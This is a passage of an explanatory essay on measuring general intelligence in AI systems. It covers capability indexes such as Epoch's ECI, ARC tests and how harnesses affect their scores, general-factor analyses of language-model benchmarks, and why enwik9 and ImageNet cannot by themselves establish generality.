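½ × c₁v₁ × c₂v₂ × sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the two tests as seen from the origin. A specialist that scores zero on one test has an AIQ of zero, which suits a measure of general ability. But c₁, c₂ and θ are the same for every system, so the ranking depends only on v₁ × v₂. That ranking reverses between the two scales above, with A ahead by 0.81 to 0.71 on the first and B ahead by 0.26 to 0.13 on the second. Measuring complexity and dissimilarity would therefore not solve the original problem of how to scale the scores.

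The measure could be more useful with a larger set of tests, but the evidence so far is limited. Pereyda and Holder tried it on four sets of small pictures and two pole-balancing tasks, which together seemed to cover only about two dimensions of the space. They leave large multimodal tasks to future work. They had to convert pole-balancing into labelled pictures to compare it with picture-labelling, and a tester would need a similar common format before combining ImageNet with enwik9.

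### Estimating ability from many benchmarks

Schools have a related problem when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the pupils' ability and the exams' difficulty together. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rates AI models on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

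expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model needs to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

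The method can compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Suppose benchmarks P and Q both have a slope of 0.1. Model X was tested only on P and model Y only on Q, and both scored 50%. A third model, M, scored 73% on P and 50% on Q. The formula puts M's capability 10 points above P's difficulty and equal to Q's, so Q is 10 points harder than P. X's capability equals P's difficulty and Y's equals Q's, so Y is 10 points more capable than X.

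Without M, there would be no basis for comparison, because raising Q's difficulty and Y's capability by the same amount would leave every expected score unchanged. With real data, the slopes also have to be estimated, so each benchmark needs results from several models of different ability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score, but they left out models tested on three benchmarks or fewer so that the remaining results overlapped enough, since two scales are hard to join when they share few results. According to a third-party summary titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic keeps its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones because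 too few results connect the two sets.

### The index in its current form

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score means little except in comparison with other models' scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174.

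The index now uses a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that one reason for the change was to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Each AI model gets an average and a 90% interval. To be included, it needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

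Capability is hard to estimate from scores near 0% or 100%. In a toy model in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on a hard mathematics benchmark gives an estimate of 161.6 with an uncertainty of 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176 with an uncertainty of 4. Perfect scores are a particular problem because the formula never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 99.9%. With a slope of 0.1, a model expected to score 99.9% is 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while one expected to score 99.99% is 92 points above it. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cut-off affects the results.

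The choice of benchmarks also affects the combined score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows the effect of the selection by recalculating each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trails it 164 to 167 on software.

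The choice of benchmarks matters less over a wider range of models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with an index built from a different set of benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. The ECI is therefore more reliable for telling a strong model from a weak one than for ordering two models a couple of points apart.

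### Adding enwik9 and ImageNet to the index

Neither enwik9 nor ImageNet is in the index. If a tester added them, their relative weights would come from the slopes and noise levels fitted to many systems' results, not from the tester's preference. This would improve on a simple average if one number can describe ability on both tests. Ho and colleagues admit that a single number can't fully describe a model, although Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks.

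The tester would still have to convert bits per byte into a score from 0 to 1, the only kind the index can use. With the formula 1 − bits/8, A's text score of 0.89 would count towards the four informative scores required for each model, but B's 0.91 would not. Both would count on the stretched scale.

ImageNet's wrong labels would cause another problem. When Epoch AI knows a benchmark's error rate, it rescales the scores so that the highest achievable score becomes 100%. A model that always gave the true answer would score at most 87.9% on ImageNet's original labels, so rescaling would turn EVA-02's 90.7% into 103%. The calculation would work better with the corrected labels.

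Most of all, the tester would need many more systems with results on both benchmarks, or on one of them and several benchmarks already in the index. Multimodal models could supply these results because they can also be tested on most of the other benchmarks. The compressor nncp and the classifier EVA-02 can be tested on too few of them to qualify. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field.

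## What benchmark results show about generality

Suppose the laboratory's system does very well on both benchmarks. Before accepting that it is a general intelligence, the tester needs to separate three qualities that people often run together:

- Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do.
- Level is how well it does them.
- Learning capacity is how readily it picks up a task it could not do before.

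A score on enwik9 or ImageNet directly measures only the level a system reaches at one task. A chess program has a very high level but almost no breadth, while a ten-year-old can do thousands of things, most of them only fairly well, and learns new ones every week. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by both breadth and level, while Chollet's definition is about learning capacity.

### A script with two specialists

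The laboratory's system could be a short script that sends any text to the compressor cmix and any photograph to the image classifier EVA-02. Such a script would have one of the best text totals in the world and would beat GPT-5.4 by about 19 points on the photographs, but it couldn't answer a question, follow an instruction or add two numbers.

The script's compressor, cmix, learns while it compresses, so it would also compress a Finnish novel or a spreadsheet fairly well. But it can use what it has learned only to predict more of the same file.

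The two scores alone would not expose the script. A few further tests would:

| Further test | What the script would do |
|---|---|
| Ask a question about an article | Compress the question |
| Show it a seagull, which is not on ImageNet's list | Give the name of something else |
| Show it five pictures of a new kind of object and ask it to find a sixth | Fail, because EVA-02's list of names is fixed |
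| Describe an invented animal in words, then ask which of four drawings shows it | Fail, because cmix can't pass the description to EVA-02 |

The invented animal test is the most useful of these because the system has to apply information from text to a picture. Adding more specialist models that handle only text or only pictures would not help. A developer who expected the test could add a multimodal model to the script, but the script would then contain a fairly general system and should get some credit for that.

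High scores on both benchmarks are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for generality. Untrained people find ImageNet's list of names extremely hard to use, a blind adult can't label any of the photographs, and someone who reads only Chinese would predict English text badly. GPT-5.4 can do far more than EVA-02, yet it labels the photographs less accurately.

The scores can still be evidence of generality, but how strong that evidence is depends on what else could have produced them. If the tester thinks a general system has a 10% chance of matching the script's scores and a pair of specialists has an 80% chance, seeing those scores should multiply the tester's odds in favour of the specialists by eight. If the tester instead knows that the system is a single multimodal model that nobody tuned for either test, good scores are reasonable evidence of wider skills.

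### Chollet's argument that skill can be bought

François Chollet's objection to fixed tests would apply even to a system with thousands of skills. As ARC Prize puts the argument, skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience, so a developer who gives a system enough of either can bring it to almost any level of skill. The score then reflects the developer's resources and ingenuity, and provides little evidence of how the system would handle a problem nobody had prepared it for.

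EVA-02 was trained on about 1,280 labelled ImageNet pictures per class. Shankar and colleagues trained five people, who could consult 100 example photographs per class and whose accuracy was in the same range. By Chollet's standard, the people were much better learners at this task, although they also had decades of visual experience.

The argument applies less to enwik9. The rules count built-in knowledge toward the total size, and a program that learns during compression has no experience except the file itself. An enwik9 total is therefore closer to a measure of learning efficiency than ImageNet accuracy is. But contestants have had access to the file for twenty years, and Chollet's definition requires problems that the developers did not anticipate.

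ARC Prize also objects to tests that use English, because a language is a product of culture and gives an advantage to any system trained on it. Its own tests are meant to require only "core knowledge", such as a sense of what an object is, which people have from birth or acquire very early. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

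### The present state of the ARC tests

AI systems have now largely solved these tests too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles in results released on 4 December. The best entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%.

Commercial models have done even better on ARC-AGI-3, but their results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its input and controls what it retains between turns. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in September with a standard harness, which kept only the notes it wrote. With a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100% with the second harness.

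Other companies' models show the same effect. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100% by placing it in a larger agent system. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game, while no leading model had solved more than the first level with the official harness. Even a test of learning capacity therefore measures a model together with its harness, and the tester has to decide whether the claim of intelligence is about the model or the harness.

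Developers may also be able to raise ARC scores through engineering and extra training without making their systems more general. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes entries that scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two competitions' public leaderboards. The work included shrinking a 176-billion-parameter model to fit the permitted hardware and running several agents that wrote and tested programs for each puzzle. One entry for each test used a model trained further by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Frieder attributes the scores to many such choices, none of which was decisive on its own.

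Much of this comes from the developers' ingenuity, which Chollet wanted to keep out of the measurement. But nobody trained the model on the test games, so it still had to learn each game as it played. The developers gave it skill at learning a certain kind of puzzle, which is more than a set of stored answers. The ARC scores don't show how far that skill extends beyond grids and small games.

Efficiency is also hard to compare between people and models. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, but this counts only experience within the game and leaves out what the model learned in training. ARC Prize could argue that training on internet text should help little because the games need only core knowledge. That is plausible for facts, but less so for general habits of play, which a model could learn from the many descriptions of games online.

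Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) make a different criticism in *On the Measure of a Model*. They compared language models' ARC scores with people's preferences among the models' answers, and with results on practical tasks such as picking out names and dates from text. The models with the highest ARC scores often did not do best on the other measures. This is a good reason not to choose an assistant by its ARC score, but it doesn't refute Chollet, who was trying to measure learning, not usefulness.

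ARC Prize describes the tests as a way to find the "residual gap" between AI and people. On this view, a perfect score shows only that the remaining differences are outside what the tests measure, not that the system is an AGI. The history of the series also supports Chollet's original point, because developers can work towards a puzzle format once it is public, and ARC Prize has had to design new kinds of test to stay ahead of them.

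### Why two tests cannot identify a general factor

Psychologists study generality by looking at how scores on many tests vary together. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or g, accounts for this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that g typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

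The laboratory's system can't reveal a factor on its own, because a correlation between two tests requires results from many systems. Suppose the tester runs a large number of systems on enwik9 and ImageNet and reverses the text scores so that higher is better. If a single factor accounts for everything the two tests share, their correlation is the product of their loadings, where a test's loading λ is its own correlation with the factor:

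r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

A correlation of 0.72 determines only the product of the two loadings, so they could be 0.9 and 0.8, 0.75 and 0.96, or many other pairs.

A third test provides two more correlations. If r₁₃ is 0.63 and r₂₃ is 0.56, then λ₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃ = 0.81, so the three loadings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. But three equations in three unknowns usually have a solution, so a good fit is no evidence that a single factor explains the correlations. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so the data can contradict the single-factor theory, which requires r₁₂ × r₃₄, r₁₃ × r₂₄ and r₁₄ × r₂₃ to be equal, apart from chance variation.

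Principal component analysis, a related method, does produce a result for two tests, but the result is easy to misread. If the tests have a positive correlation r, the main component always explains (1 + r)/2 of the variation. Two unrelated tests would give 50%, so the 86% that comes from a correlation of 0.72 is weaker evidence of general ability than it sounds.

### General factors among language models

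Studies of language models have used enough tests to avoid this problem, and they usually find one large factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it, so a model that does well on one benchmark will probably do well on the others.

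They also gave ten multimodal models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. One was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker supplies the missing pattern in a three-by-three grid. The models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average scores on general benchmarks, though with so few models the true correlation could be quite different.

The models generally did worse with pictures than with words. In a game of searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 with only a picture of the boxes, and 0.989 when it also had the information in words. People who took the test did about equally well in both formats. The tester therefore has reason to look at the ImageNet score separately, even for a model with excellent results on text.

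An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a factor that explained about 66% of the variation in 591 models' scores on twelve benchmarks. Krakauer reports that they called it achievement instead of intelligence because they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This fits Chollet's argument, since models with more training data could do better on every benchmark without being better learners.

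### How the factor has changed over time

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had results on all five main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and science. The main component explained 90% of the variation in scores.

Part of this came from steady progress. Later models are better at almost everything, so pooling old and new models makes scores on all the tests correlate. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's upward trend over time, the share dropped to 77%.

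Krakauer also analysed four periods separately, using the four benchmarks with the most complete results.

| Period | Models | Variation explained by the main component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer describes this as a rise and fall. In the second period, developers all built bigger versions of much the same model, so the models' abilities grew together. Later, some developers focused on long chains of reasoning or tool use, and their models' strengths diverged.

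The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The first period has only three models, which can differ along only two dimensions, so the main component had to explain at least half the variation. The last period has four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. The two middle periods are more informative because they have seven models each. On five benchmarks, the share of variation explained by the main component fell from 92% in the earlier of these periods to 77% in the later one. A comparison with randomly shuffled scores supported only one factor in both periods. One general factor was therefore clearly present throughout 2023 and most of 2024, but it is much less certain that the factor shrank.

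### How the choice of models creates or removes a factor

The tester could produce a strong general factor, or none, by choosing which systems to include. In the invented scores below, a specialist gets zero on the task it can't do.

| System | Text | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Small model 1 | 30 | 40 |
| Small model 2 | 40 | 30 |
| Large model 1 | 80 | 90 |
| Large model 2 | 90 | 80 |
| Text specialist | 95 | 0 |
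| Photograph specialist | 0 | 95 |

Among the four models, the correlation between text prediction and image labelling performance is 0.92. But within each size, the model that is better at text is worse at images, so the correlation comes entirely from mixing small models with large ones. Adding the two specialists lowers it to −0.26 and eliminates the general factor.

The script that combines both specialists would score 95 on each test. Any general factor computed from the four models would rank it above all of them, although it is the narrowest of the five. A factor describes how abilities correlate in a particular group of systems, so it can support a prediction about an untested ability only for a system that resembles that group.

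Large public leaderboards have a related problem. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and found a strong general factor closely tied to model size. But many of the entries were modified copies or mixtures of a few base models, so the sample contained far fewer than 4,000 independent models. The leaderboard was also much better at identifying a strong group than at picking the best model. When the researchers ranked the models by the general factor and adjusted for influences such as shared base models, only one model from the original top 1% stayed there, though about 90% of that group stayed in the top 10%.

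They also found that training models to follow instructions improved the part of their instruction-following score that the general factor didn't explain, but tended to lower the corresponding part of their score on a story-reasoning test. So there can be trade-offs between skills even when the general factor is strong.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, asked whether such a factor measures ability or just model size. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Kearns used nineteen sets of difficult language puzzles, such as identifying sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation explained by all the factors. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on it.

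Kearns then built a model that took size into account, and the dominant factor split into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. But this model also used a new scale that stretched the differences between scores near the bottom and top. Using the new scale without adjusting for size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so most of the change came from the scale. The number of abilities researchers find can depend on how they express the scores, as can the winner of a joint ranking.

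### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues think that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality directly. They distinguish three assumptions behind existing tests:

- Generality: a good system performs well on average over a wide range of tasks.
- Stability: a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters.
- Realism: a hidden property called intelligence explains a system's success.

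They argue that only generality is needed. In their example, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three sports and succeeds. The second assumes that handball and badminton are enough, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" covering all three sports, and finds that the sports have conflicting requirements.

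The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without a theory of intelligence. But the successful engineer knew all three sports in advance, and could have done equally well by building three specialist robots and a switch. Dhar and colleagues formally define generality as a system's expected score on tasks drawn from some distribution Q. Most of the difficulty of defining generality then lies in choosing Q. The two-specialist script is among the most general systems if Q contains only enwik9 and ImageNet, but it scores close to zero if Q covers the requests people make of chatbots.

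They also propose a formula that takes the difficulty of tasks into account. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system can do, and let h̄ be the average difficulty of the tasks it succeeds at. Generality is then:

Γ = 1/S, where S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

A system gets a high generality score if its successes are close together in difficulty, as when it does all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones. The formula sensibly penalises a system that solves a few very hard problems but fails at simple ones. However, a system that can do everything up to a difficulty of 1 scores 3.46, while one that can do everything up to 4 scores only 0.43, even though it can do everything the first can and more. The formula is therefore useful only for comparing systems of similar ability, and a tester would have to report ability level as well.

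Their argument for using many tasks is stronger. They extend a result from learning theory that testing on n tasks instead of one tightens the guarantee about performance on new tasks by a factor of roughly √n, which is about 1.4 for two tasks and ten for a hundred. The result assumes that the tasks are drawn at random from the same distribution as the new ones. Mahoney and the ImageNet organisers chose their tests for particular purposes, so even the modest gain from using two tasks is not assured.

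### Why no single dataset can stand for general ability

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold odd collections of things, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper compares this museum with influential benchmarks, using ImageNet as one of its main examples.

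Raji and colleagues argue that a dataset always reflects particular people's choices, so it can't represent an ability as open-ended as seeing or understanding language. They object to researchers treating a record on ImageNet as progress towards general vision, and in turn towards general intelligence, but not to using ImageNet to compare image classifiers.

ImageNet covers a limited range of subjects. Many of its labels are breeds of dog, and its pictures are mostly photographs that people chose to put online. Enwik9 covers a wider range, but it is a single kind of writing, in one language, as it stood on one day in 2006.

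Researchers could combine many benchmarks to average out the flaws of each, but this works only for flaws that are independent of one another. Kearns makes the case for combining tests of mathematical ability, which researchers can estimate from many imperfect tests. However, Hardy and colleagues found links between test questions that none of their statistical models of ability could explain, so some flaws probably affect several benchmarks at once. Researchers would also still need a reason to include some abilities and leave out others.

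### Broader test batteries

Some researchers therefore start with a list of abilities and look for tests of each. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's list of ten abilities, which draws on psychology and neuroscience. The table compares this list with what enwik9 and ImageNet test.

| Ability | Enwik9 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | No, since the program receives exact characters | Naming objects in still photographs |
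| Generation | Only indirectly, through probabilities | No |
| Attention | Picking out useful earlier text | Choosing the labelled object |
| Learning | Yes, for a program that learns during the test | Only before the test |
| Memory | Facts, names and earlier passages | What each class looks like |
| Reasoning | Occasionally | Very little |
| Metacognition, or knowledge of one's own thinking | Partly, since misplaced confidence costs bits | No |
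| Executive functions, such as planning | No | No |
| Problem solving | Very little | No |
| Social cognition | Very little | No |

Even where the table shows some overlap, the benchmarks test only a small part of the ability. Perception also includes sound, movement and depth, and learning to drive is quite different from a compressor adjusting its weights.

DeepMind proposes to test each ability with several tasks, keep the questions private and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults. That sample would give a clearly better human comparison than ImageNet's, which used only a handful of researchers. Many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and Kelly say the gaps are largest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five abilities.

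Hendrycks and colleagues' definition has ten equally weighted areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Enwik9 mainly tests knowledge, reading and memory retrieval, and ImageNet tests visual processing. Full marks in all four areas would total 40%, and neither benchmark fully covers any of them.

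Equal weights are also a choice, and they let a system make up for having almost no long-term memory by doing well in mathematics. A laboratory could also build ten specialists for ten published kinds of test and connect them with a script. Keeping the questions private would stop the system from memorising answers, but its developers could still prepare for the format. The tester would learn more by adding tasks that the laboratory has not seen before and that need several abilities at once. For example, the system could listen to someone explain the rules of a new card game, look at a photograph of a hand and say what to play.
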